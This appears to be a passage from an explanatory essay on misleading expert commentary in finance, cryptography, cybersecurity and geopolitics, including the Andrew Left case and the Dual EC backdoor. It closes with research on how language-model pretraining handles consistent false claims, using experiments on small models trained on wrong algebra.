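A sale alone proves little, because the manager may have needed cash or disagreed with the analyst. Hirshleifer and colleagues therefore looked at competitions in which fund managers vote for the best analysts. Managers were more likely to vote for analysts whose recommended shares they had sold more often. A manager who had ignored bad advice would have no reason to vote for the analyst who gave it. Hirshleifer and colleagues interpret the votes as a reward for private information.

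Among shares that had all received favourable public recommendations, those the voting managers bought performed better than those they sold, as one would expect if the managers had received a franker opinion. There are other explanations. For instance, a good manager might pick winners without help and vote for an analyst who was useful in some other way. But it would then be odd for managers to vote for the analysts whose public advice they had most often traded against.

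The study is evidence that professionals reward this behaviour, but it does not establish what fraction of "buy" ratings conceal a private "sell". Hirshleifer and colleagues also point out that an analyst's record of public recommendations is an imperfect guide to ability. A language model that learned to rank analysts by their public picks could place a very well-informed one near the bottom.

Small investors are the clearest losers in this arrangement, and the connected fund gains. Rival funds with no link to the analyst also see only the public rating, so the arrangement comes closer than most to misleading competitors. But large investors already discount ratings, and the analyst gains by keeping the information exclusive, whether or not a rival is fooled.

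### Andrew Left and the trade behind the tweet

On June 1, 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left, who published stock commentary under the name Citron Research, on 13 of 17 fraud counts. Left was best known as an activist short seller. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Activist short sellers also publish reasons why the price should fall.

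Left sometimes bet on a rise instead of a fall. A Department of Justice press release, *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, describes how he promoted the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2018. He wrote to a portfolio manager proposing to "make some fast money" with a thesis that Nvidia's shares had fallen too far. He suggested assembling the best ideas from the past quarter's analyst notes. Later that morning he bet that the shares would rise, partly through options that expired three days later.

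Citron then announced on Twitter that it was buying Nvidia, which was trading at about $143.64, and expected the price to reach $165 before it reached $120. Less than two hours later, Left sold everything he had bought before the announcement and made at least $960,000. The shares were then at about $150 to $151, roughly a third of the way to his target. They rose as high as $154 that day and fell to $144 the next, so a follower who bought at $150 and held overnight was losing money.

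None of this shows that the case for Nvidia was wrong. A reader could have learned something true about the company from the tweet and still have been misled about Left, who was not waiting for the stock to reach $165. The thesis may also have contained little new. If Left did assemble it from other analysts' notes, a person who read both the notes and the tweet, or a model trained on both, would have encountered the same ideas twice under different authors' names.

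Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud* recounts a similar trade in the opposite direction, as described by prosecutors. Early on January 8, 2019, Left bet against Roku, a maker of streaming devices, and at 9:41 a.m. he called it "uninvestible" on Twitter. He later said he was watching Roku "from the side", as though he had no money in it. According to the government, he made $700,000 from the bet that day.

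The government said Left made more than $21 million from all these trades between March 2018 and October 2023. The Department of Justice's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* adds that he placed orders in advance to trade against his own recommendations, chose shares popular with small investors, and boasted that it was like "taking candy from a baby".

Left seems to have worked with professionals more often than he targeted them. According to the department's summary in *United States v. Andrew Left*, the indictment alleged that he hid Citron's financial relationship with a hedge fund by fabricating invoices and sending payments through a third party. Left also sometimes published other people's commentary as his own. A reader who believed that Citron was independent could therefore be wrong about who wrote a piece and who stood to gain from it.

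### The half-truth theory

Left had warned his readers that he might trade at any time. According to a newsletter writer who attended most of the trial, prosecutors answered that he said he "may transact" when he knew that he would. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Judge Virginia Phillips's jury instructions also relied on the idea of a half-truth. Left had omitted his plan to get out of his positions.

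The government drew on an earlier ruling, *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023), in which a court held that someone who publicly recommends shares takes on a duty to tell the whole truth. A different judge accepted the same reasoning in the SEC's separate civil lawsuit against Left. As Stempel reported for Reuters, that judge said reasonable investors would want to know whether Left and Citron were following their own recommendations.

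Lawyers at Fenwick, a firm that represents the kind of company short sellers attack, welcomed the verdict as useful to such companies. But the firm's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) acknowledges that the government's case did not depend on Left's reports being untrue, and that some of his targets drew regulators' attention for fraud. Left wrote after the verdict, "Not once did anyone say I lied", in a post quoted in InvestmentNews' *Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud scheme*.

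That reply works better for what he wrote about companies than for what he said about himself. According to the Department of Justice, he called one company a "fraud" on CNBC and then claimed to have closed only a small part of his position, when he had closed most of it earlier that day. If so, his claim about the position was an ordinary false statement.

Left also argued that forcing commentators to disclose their trading plans would violate their freedom of speech. He said his readers lost only information about his intentions, since they received the shares they paid for. The trial court rejected these arguments, but he may raise them again on appeal.

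Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the jurors filled in an outdated verdict form and also found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. Left asked for a mistrial. Judge Phillips scheduled sentencing for August 31, 2026, and Left said he would appeal.

His earlier record shows that accuracy and candour don't always go together. *The Wall Street Journal* examined 111 reports in which Citron had bet against companies between 2001 and 2014. A year after publication, 90 of the shares had fallen and 21 had risen, and the average change was a fall of 42%. The reports themselves may have caused some of the drop, and they predate the trades in the criminal case. Prosecutors said that from 2018 Left published fewer reports and more tweets with extreme price targets. Still, someone who ignored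 Citron because of its motives would have missed many accurate warnings.

In a 2012 report, Left alleged that the Chinese property developer Evergrande was insolvent. A Hong Kong tribunal found in 2016 that he had published false or misleading claims, and banned him from trading there for five years. In 2021 Evergrande signalled that it could not pay the interest on its debts of about $300 billion. That doesn't prove it was insolvent in 2012, but a model that learned from the tribunal's finding alone might have dismissed a warning about a company that later failed.

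### New fine print

Other short sellers began to change their disclosures after prosecutors charged Left in 2024. According to Institutional Investor, the firm Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its position once a report came out. It now adds "possibly all". Its founder, Carson Block, calls this the "Left Disclosure", partly as a protest.

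Block thinks the judge's instruction to the jury was wrong. The half-truth rule comes from a Supreme Court case about what the company Omnicare told investors in an official filing. Block argues that Citron made no such filing and owed no special duty to people who read stock tips on Twitter.

Kerrisdale Capital, another short-selling firm, worded its disclosure more sarcastically. It tells readers to assume that it bet heavily against the company immediately before publication and will buy the shares back immediately afterwards.

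These statements are more useful than a warning that the author "may" trade, because they describe what the author expects to do. But if a firm prints the same disclosure on every report, readers can't tell which short positions it plans to hold into next year and which it plans to close the same day. The warning can also disappear as a claim spreads. Major news outlets repeated Left's Nvidia tweet, so a reader of the news, or a model trained on it, might see his price target without Citron's disclaimers.

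The changes may have another drawback if they reflect fear of prosecution as well as greater honesty. Some investors who fund activist short sellers told Institutional Investor that they were waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to continue. If activist short sellers lose funding, they may publish less misleading commentary about companies, but also fewer accusations of fraud, some of which are right.

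### What analysts get right

Analysts' work can be valuable despite their conflicts of interest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite two studies in which analysts with more accurate earnings forecasts also made more profitable recommendations, which would be surprising if recommendations were mainly sales talk. Large investors, who have the most experience of analysts' incentives, still bought when ratings went up and followed the direction of new forecasts, and with so much money at stake they would have little reason to respond to noise.

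The incentive to flatter companies may also be weaker than it looks. Two other studies that Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite found that favourable ratings did not win banks the business of selling a company's shares. Analysts might still praise a company because they hope to win that business, or because angry managers can stop talking to them.

Hirshleifer and colleagues' results also depend on analysts having useful information, because private tips could not have made the fund managers' purchases outperform their sales unless the tips were informative. Earlier research they cite likewise found that analysts pass useful information to fund managers through social connections.

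Published research may also be more optimistic than analysts' work as a whole. Analysts at investment funds write for colleagues who will trade on their advice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite a study that found these analysts less optimistic than brokerage analysts, who write for outside clients. Most of what fund analysts write stays inside the firm, so public training data would contain far more work by brokerage analysts. For training a model, the brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts would be better data than their ratings.

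## How common is misleading analysis in security and geopolitics?

Nobody has a good estimate. In finance, researchers can compare thousands of ratings with forecasts that the same analysts made for the same shares, but security and geopolitics have no such data. Most of the evidence comes from a few cases that leaks, forensic work or the deceivers themselves exposed. These cases distort the public record in different ways, and in one the accusation of deception was mostly wrong.

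### A random-number standard with a hidden key

Encryption relies on numbers that outsiders can't guess. Computers produce most of them with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. In June 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. The generator came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American communications and also intercepts foreign ones.

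Readers of the standard had no easy way to know that. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found no document from the time that named the NSA as the source, and the standard listed two NIST employees as its authors. At a public workshop in 2004, Don Johnson of Entrust presented Dual EC and justified its slowness by saying it offered "increased assurance".

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator multiplies *Q* by a secret number *s* and outputs most of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate. It then multiplies *P* by *s* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as its next secret number.

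Whoever chose the points could have kept a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. An eavesdropper who knows *d* and sees one output can reconstruct the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. The result is *sP*, which contains the next secret number, so the eavesdropper can predict every later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each coordinate, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

The original *d* is not publicly known, so Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers tested the attack by substituting points for which they knew *d*. They needed at most two or three seconds on a cluster of 16 processors to break a connection that used one version of BSAFE, a software library from the company RSA Security.

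Some people who passed on the NSA's assurances seem not to have understood them. John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors, wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside his draft explanation of Dual EC's security and asked for help. In October 2004 he asked Johnson where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that there was another way to generate it, which would have made *d* much harder for the designers to know. But the NSA had "kyboshed this idea", and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

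In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reviewed what went wrong. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether Dual EC contained a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain one.

Outside experts published accurate warnings about Dual EC, but for years the public record also contained an official standard that contradicted them. In 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the algorithm's output was measurably biased. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained how a back door could work. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm. More than 50 validated cryptographic modules eventually included Dual EC. It was also the default in BSAFE,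 and Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it so.

The evidence that the NSA planted the weakness is strong, though the agency has not admitted it. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm it. Another leaked document described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Richard George, a former NSA technical director, later said he had told the people writing the standard that nobody else would use something so slow and ugly. Michael Wertheimer, the agency's research director, called its failure to drop Dual EC "regrettable" in an article quoted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*. An open letter in *Notices of the AMS* (2015), a journal for mathematicians, accused Wertheimer of misleading readers by leaving out the evidence against the agency.

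Ignoring everything the NSA recommended would also have been a mistake. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who took part in the NIST review, wrote that the agency had an "undeniable incentive" to weaken standards, but also credited it with strengthening two earlier standards. Models of reputation predict this mixture, since an adviser needs a record of good advice before a bad recommendation can do much harm.

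### Forged fingerprints

The misleading claim about Dual EC was in the published documents, but the makers of Olympic Destroyer published nothing and left analysts to reach a false conclusion themselves. This malware took down the website and Wi-Fi of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony on February 9, 2018. Security companies soon published technical clues that pointed variously to North Korea, China and Russia.

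Investigators often identify attackers by comparing new malware with old. One clue is the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave inside a file to show which versions built it. Part of the malware Olympic Destroyer had the same header as a file made by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. In March 2018, the Russian security company Kaspersky showed that this header was forged. The header listed tools from the 1990s, but the program contained traces of much newer ones.

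In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The British government said Russian intelligence had disguised itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers. No court has tested the charges, because the officers are not in custody.

Analysts who blamed North Korea in February 2018 made an honest mistake, and counting how many agreed would not have helped if they had all relied on the same planted clue. Evidence that others could check did help. Kaspersky might have had reasons to be careful about a case involving Russia, but anyone with the file could compare its header with its code.

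Forgeries also make genuine clues less useful. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that Lazarus carried out an attack, then finds a header that appears in half of Lazarus's attacks and in one in a thousand attacks by others. The chance rises to 99.5%. If other attackers forge the header one time in ten, it rises only to 68%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state might benefit from forging evidence even after investigators discover the forgery.

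### Accurate reports about the wrong sample

Security companies can distort the record through their choice of which attacks to write about, even if they publish nothing false. For *A tale of two cybers* (2021), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from security companies and 71 from independent research centres.

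Companies publish these reports for free, largely to advertise their paid services, so Maschmeyer and his colleagues expected them to favour sophisticated attacks, well-known attackers and victims with money. Activists, journalists and charities seldom buy expensive protection. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to such civil society groups. The threat was the main subject in 22 of these reports, a secondary subject in 30 and a passing mention in the other 30. Only eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 51 countries by 2018.

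The 13% figure doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The independent reports don't establish that share either. Many came from Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs and which looks for attacks on civil society. The study acknowledges that independent reporting has its own slant.

Reporting on APT28, a Russian hacking group, provides better evidence. SecureWorks, a security company, found that 36% of the targets in a 2016 phishing campaign by the group belonged to civil society, second only to the military at 41%. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in another campaign. But only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two focused on it. A share of reports is not directly comparable with a share of targets, but someone who read all 57 could easily think the group targeted activists only occasionally.

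Commercial reports also attributed attacks on civil society mostly to China, Russia or Iran, naming one of them in 35 of the 40 cases in which they blamed a state. The independent reports attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. These numbers are small, and China, Russia and Iran may well be responsible for more attacks than most countries.

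In one report, the security company Trend Micro described a group that attacked governments, hospitals and high-tech firms. The technical appendix listed a web domain named after Tibetan news, but the report did not discuss what the domain implied about the group's targets. The authors may have thought it unimportant, or not noticed it.

Maschmeyer and his colleagues call these "failures of omission rather than commission". Companies also have an innocent reason to write mostly about attacks on their customers, which are the attacks they see most often. In a Cybersecurity Dive article, the security executive Lenny Zeltser defended companies that concentrate on areas where they have direct expertise, and said publicly funded organisations could fill the gap. Most of this reporting is therefore probably not misleading commentary in the strict sense, but it has a similar effect on someone who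 learns mainly from it. Fact-checking every sentence would not correct that effect, because the missing attacks are described in other documents or not at all.

### Saying that something is missing

Experts can also withhold information and say so. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose.

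Readers of this statement know less than the companies do, but they know roughly what they are missing. They also learned that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, so they can switch to those without knowing which older algorithms are at risk. With Dual EC, readers did not know to ask about the missing fact.

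The companies are open about keeping a secret, but outsiders still can't check the rest of their statement. They have to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat to the public, and a company might want to avoid panic or advertise its models. The companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. This is expensive, so it is some evidence that they are sincere.

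The companies can publish details when they think it is safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic said that neither finding affected systems then in use. Someone who knew only about the July findings, or a model trained before December, could reasonably but wrongly conclude that AI had found no weaknesses in the cryptography people rely on.

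The December statement also urges readers to follow advice from the NSA, but those who remember the agency's role in Dual EC might hesitate. One reason for more confidence this time is that NIST chose its post-quantum algorithms through a public competition, in which cryptographers from many countries tried to break one another's designs.

### The Farewell affair

*The Farewell Dossier*, an unusually candid account published by the CIA, describes a deception in which the agency took part. Gus Weiss, who wrote it, proposed the plan while on President Reagan's National Security Council staff. In 1981, France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel code-named Farewell, who had supplied some 4,000 documents on a Soviet programme to collect Western technology. According to Weiss, the KGB officers responsible for the programme, known as Line X, had obtained between two-thirds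 and three-quarters of what Moscow asked for, and much Soviet research depended on Western research.

The documents included a list of what Line X still wanted. In January 1982, Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States let the Soviets obtain versions of those items that looked genuine but would later fail. Weiss writes that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft.

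Weiss thought the plan would work even if a double agent exposed it. The Soviets would then doubt everything Line X had collected, including the genuine material, and might throw much of it away. Suspicion caused harm in France instead. In 1985, President Mitterrand came to believe, mistakenly according to Weiss, that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, and he fired the head of the French service.

The affair is good evidence that a government will deceive a rival's experts when it knows what they are looking for. It is weaker evidence about published analysis, because the Americans passed the false material through channels that the KGB used for spying, and the Soviets trusted it partly because they thought they had stolen it. People tend to trust leaked or stolen documents more because they seem candid, and this case is a reason not to do so automatically.

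Weiss's account also has limits, because he was describing his own idea in the CIA's in-house journal and gives no Soviet evidence for his claims that the operation had "great success" and "was never detected". He also acknowledges that falling oil prices and an already failing economy hurt the Soviet Union. Weiss mentions the faulty turbines but no explosion. In a 2004 memoir, however, the former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed wrote that sabotaged software had caused an enormous pipeline explosion in 1982. A former KGB official denied this.

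### The missile test that was supposedly rigged

In June 1984, a US Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space during the Homing Overlay Experiment, after three earlier attempts missed. The hit helped make missile defence look feasible. In 1993, the New York Times reported claims by four unnamed former Reagan officials that the Army had rigged the result to fool Moscow.

Other newspapers repeated the story. The Independent wrote that the two missiles had allegedly carried radio beacons to guide them together, and quoted a Pentagon scientist as saying "We rigged the test". The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* repeated a claim that the aim was also to secure money from Congress. Both were relaying the New York Times report, so all three articles relied on the same anonymous sources.

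*Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, a commentary in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that officials with direct knowledge of the tests firmly denied any foul play. According to Aviation Week (1993), Army officials also denied it but acknowledged that some of their actions could have been misinterpreted.

*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report Congress requested from its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to deceive the Soviets about its interceptor tests. If an interceptor narrowly missed, the department meant to make the miss look like a hit so that the Soviets would overestimate American technology. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the department dropped it before the third.

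GAO concluded that in the successful fourth test, an infrared sensor rather than a beacon had guided the interceptor, and the collision rather than an explosive charge had destroyed the target. The Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, and the Defense Department did not tell Congress about this change or the deception plan. GAO considered the change reasonable and found that the Army had not misrepresented the test. Still, someone who knew only that the interceptor had hit its target might have overestimated how well it would do against an enemy warhead.

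The accusers were right that officials had planned to deceive Moscow, but wrong about the test that mattered. Someone who read only the coverage up to 1993 would have learned a false story about deception, probably from journalists who reported it in good faith. GAO's findings don't show whether the plan led the Soviets to believe anything false. Weiss writes that Soviet leaders took American missile defence much more seriously than American commentators did, but the Soviet leaders could have had many reasons for that.

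### Why military doctrine is often sincere

If the Defense Department had faked a hit, Congress and most American engineers would have read the same false result as Moscow. This problem supports a strong argument for trusting some of what governments publish. A military manual has to teach thousands of a country's own officers how to fight, so a false one would train them for the wrong war, even if rivals believed it too.

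Heinz Guderian's 1937 book *Achtung – Panzer!* is a well-known example of sincere public analysis. The German general argued for concentrating tanks and supporting them from the air, and Germany fought in much that way in Poland and France a few years later. Guderian needed to persuade other German officers, and he could hardly have done that without setting out his real views.

The argument is weaker when a government can correct the false version privately, as it easily can if only a few people need the truth. Correcting it for an entire army is risky. Dual EC avoided this problem because its back door opens only with a secret key. The US Defense Department used the algorithm itself, but the back door need not endanger a government that keeps the key to itself.

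The argument also applies less to promises and speeches, which don't tell soldiers what to do. In 1982 the Soviet Union publicly pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. After German reunification, researchers found East German military documents describing Warsaw Pact plans and exercises for early nuclear strikes. According to Weiss, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev privately told colleagues in 1971, at the start of détente (the easing of relations with the West), that they had to "string along with the capitalists for a while".

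A military manual written in good faith can still be a poor forecast of what an army will do, because armies write about capabilities they hope to have and commanders depart from doctrine in a crisis. But for a model trained on public text, manuals and training materials are probably better evidence of what a military intends than its government's statements to foreigners.

### Who pays for expert opinion

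Think tanks publish much of the expert commentary on foreign policy, and some take money from governments and companies with an interest in their conclusions. In 2014, Eric Lipton, Brooke Williams and Nicholas Confessore reported in the New York Times that Norway had agreed to pay the Center for Global Development in Washington $5 million to press American officials to double spending on a foreign aid programme. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution's centre in Qatar, told the newspaper that he had been warned in his job interview not to criticise the Qatari government in his papers. Qatar was a major donor to Brookings. The institutes said that donors did not determine their findings.

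In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute added up donations to 50 leading American think tanks. Over five years, foreign governments gave at least $110 million and Pentagon contractors at least $34 million. These are minimums because many think tanks disclose donations only as ranges, and 18 of the 50 disclosed no donors. The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank that campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy.

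These sums are evidence of a motive but not of insincerity. Without bribing anyone, an arms maker can help analysts who already think the country needs more weapons to publish more. Each paper could then be sincere even if the literature as a whole leans towards the donors' views. Ali's story describes a different problem, in which experts leave out criticism they believe is justified. Nobody knows enough experts' private opinions to say which problem is more common.

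Some state propaganda also ends up in models' training data, but readers can discount it more easily than a think tank's report because it often has a government's name on it. The report has the institute's name on it, and a newspaper that quotes it may not mention the institute's donors.

### Why the known cases give no rate

The number of exposed deceptions doesn't measure how often experts mislead, because it leaves out every deception that succeeded and stayed secret. If investigators know of ten cases and half of all deceptions come to light, there were 20. If one in a hundred comes to light, there were 1,000. Investigators would know of the same ten cases either way, so they can't tell from those cases which total is correct.

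The chance of exposure also varies. Dual EC became a scandal because cryptographers could study the algorithm and Snowden leaked documents. Olympic Destroyer's deception was exposed because its makers left a mismatch in a file. The Farewell operation is public because people on the winning side wanted to talk about it. A deception that left no technical traces and gave its makers nothing to boast about would probably be missing from any list. Famous cases also tend to involve large governments and high stakes, so they reveal little about an ordinary consultant who slants a report to please a client.

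Estimating how common misleading analysis is also requires knowing how much analysis is published in total. Even 1,000 misleading documents would be a small share of what governments, security companies and think tanks publish in a year, though a few could have a large effect if many others copied them. Some accusations are also false, as with the 1984 missile test, so a count of suspected cases can be too high as well as too low.

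Researchers could better estimate how common misleading analysis is by choosing old public analyses at random, before knowing whether anyone had questioned them, and comparing each with its author's private papers once archives open. This would include deceptions that nobody noticed at the time. It would still miss authors who never wrote down what they really thought, and it would describe the governments of decades ago rather than the experts whose work models are trained on today.

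## What does training do with false claims that agree with one another?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what authors write, whether or not it is true. Errors tend to cancel out when authors make different mistakes, but if they all make the same false claim, the prediction task does little to push the model towards the truth. In the most direct experiments so far, small models favoured consistent falsehoods about as much as correct answers. Researchers do not appear to have trained a model on real commentary written to mislead rivals, so the evidence comes from related cases such as wrong algebra, invented facts and planted claims about brands.

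### Why prediction favours the common answer

At each point in a training document, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose ten otherwise similar reports contain the phrase "the company's debt is", and seven continue with "manageable" and three with "dangerous". The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "manageable" a 70% chance and "dangerous" 30%. If the debt is dangerous, a model that gave "dangerous" a 99% chance and "manageable" 1% would be right about the company, but its average penalty would be 3.23.

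*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that pretraining naturally leads models to give claims probabilities that match how often they turn up, and that this calibration leads to errors. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of common misconceptions, is based on the same idea, that a model trained to predict human text is likely to repeat false claims that people often state. Developers can move models away from these frequencies with further training, but rewarding correct answers is much easier in algebra than in forecasts of what a government will do.

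Telling true statements from false ones can still help a model predict text, because false statements tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the events were certainly false, but in articles that contained one such event, the chance that another was also false was about 4%. A model that tracks this pattern will predict the rest of the article slightly better. It could therefore separate true from false internally and still give a popular falsehood a high probability, since its task is to predict the document. The labels are only a rough stand-in for dishonesty, because an honest reporter can write about an event that didn't happen.

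### When errors cancel out

Suppose four of ten historians give the correct date of a treaty, and the other six each give a different wrong date. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct date a 40% chance and each wrong date 10%. If the user sets the model to choose the most probable answer, it will always give the correct date, although most of its sources were wrong. If the six had all given the same wrong date, that date would have a 60% chance, and the model would always choose it.

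*Transcendence* (2024) describes this as an implicit majority vote and tests it with chess. A model trained on the games of players below a certain rating could outplay the best of them, but only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model stick to its most probable moves. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the vote works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

Experts with the same incentive easily break that condition. If analysts all exaggerate in the same direction, a majority vote among them will keep the exaggeration.

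### Right and wrong algebra

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested what happens when truth and error are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one version of the training corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, so the answer might be given as 2x + 11. In the other version, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. The rule for brackets was to multiply only the first term, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and the answer into 2x + 5. Someone who had never seen algebra could learn this rule as easily as the real one.

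Krestnikov added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, then calculated the correct solution's share. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) gave it 59.0%. When the errors followed one rule, all four models gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%.

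Those figures below 50% do not mean that the models favoured the false rule, because its solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the correct ones got 46.7% to 49.3%.

Krestnikov also built a second corpus in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, but never both. The results there were similar at 86 million parameters but differed for smaller models, as these shares for the correct solution show:

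| Parameters | Random errors, first corpus | Random errors, second corpus | One false rule, second corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The low figures in the first column are partly due to poor algebra. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model that had seen only correct solutions gave them just 64%, because it spread so much probability over wrong ones. A score above 50% is therefore good evidence that a model prefers the truth, but one below 50% may only mean that it can't do the algebra.

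The kind of error also affected how many problems the models solved when they wrote out their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and those trained with a false rule solved 35.5%.

### A trap in the measurement

An easier test would check whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This makes models look better at recognising the truth than they are. If half the training text gives the correct answer and the other half is split evenly among *N* different errors, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/*N*. The correct answer is then more probable than any one error, although the model has no preference for the truth.

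With ten errors, each gets 0.05. In a comparison with just one of them, the truth gets 0.5 out of 0.55, or 91%. With *N* errors, the score is *N*/(*N* + 1), so it rises towards 100% as errors become more varied, even if the model learns nothing more about the truth.

In Krestnikov's experiment, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total, and 77.6% when that solution was compared with only the one error from the corpus. It ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. On the second corpus, a 3.5-million-parameter model ranked the correct solution higher in 76.3% of pairs, even though it gave that solution almost exactly 50% of the total.

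Anyone who tests a model on disputed expert claims could mistake copying for an ability to identify the truth. Suppose half the reports on a cyberattack name the real culprit, and the other half are split evenly among five innocent groups, with each report blaming one. A model could rate the real culprit as five times more likely than any other group just by matching how often the reports name each one. If the false reports had all blamed the same group, that model would rate it and the real culprit as equally likely.

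### The experiments Krestnikov withdrew as evidence

The first version of Krestnikov's paper, from March 2026, argued that models favour the truth more strongly as the false alternative becomes more complicated. The proposed reason was that training compresses text, and one set of correct rules takes less space to store than many exceptions. The current version, from November, withdraws that claim because the measurement trap affected two experiments that seemed to support it.

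In one experiment, the wrong solutions followed several false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, 3.5-million-parameter models went from ranking the correct solution above a wrong one in 79% of pairs to 90%. But the correct solution's share of the total probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The extra rules had spread the probability assigned to wrong solutions across more answers.

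The other experiment used a single rule with an increasingly long list of constants to memorise. At 86 million parameters, lengthening the list from one constant to 64 raised the correct solution's score against the error in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%. The correct solution's share of the total did not rise, going from 55.6% to 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% as the list grew. The models had become worse at predicting which false answer would appear, and comparing the correct solution with a single error made this look like a growing preference for the truth.

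Krestnikov withdrew two other claims. One was that consistent errors can make a model less than 50% likely to favour the truth, but length turned out to cause that result. The other was that models of every size favour the truth over random errors.

### One false rule that did lose ground

A false rule sometimes loses to the truth. In the experiment with lists of constants, the simplest rule stored only one constant, and the correct solution beat it at every model size, with a share of 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. The measurement trap can't explain this, because the rule allowed only one wrong answer per problem, and the two answers were almost equal in length. Krestnikov does not know which property of the rule made the difference.

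Some false systems may lose because a false story is harder to maintain when it has to agree with other things the model has learned. Krestnikov added checks to problems with consistent errors, so that work in one area of mathematics had to fit with work in another. Models then ranked the correct solution higher in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. But Krestnikov only compared pairs in this experiment and did not measure the correct solution's share of the total.

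### Larger models and predictable errors

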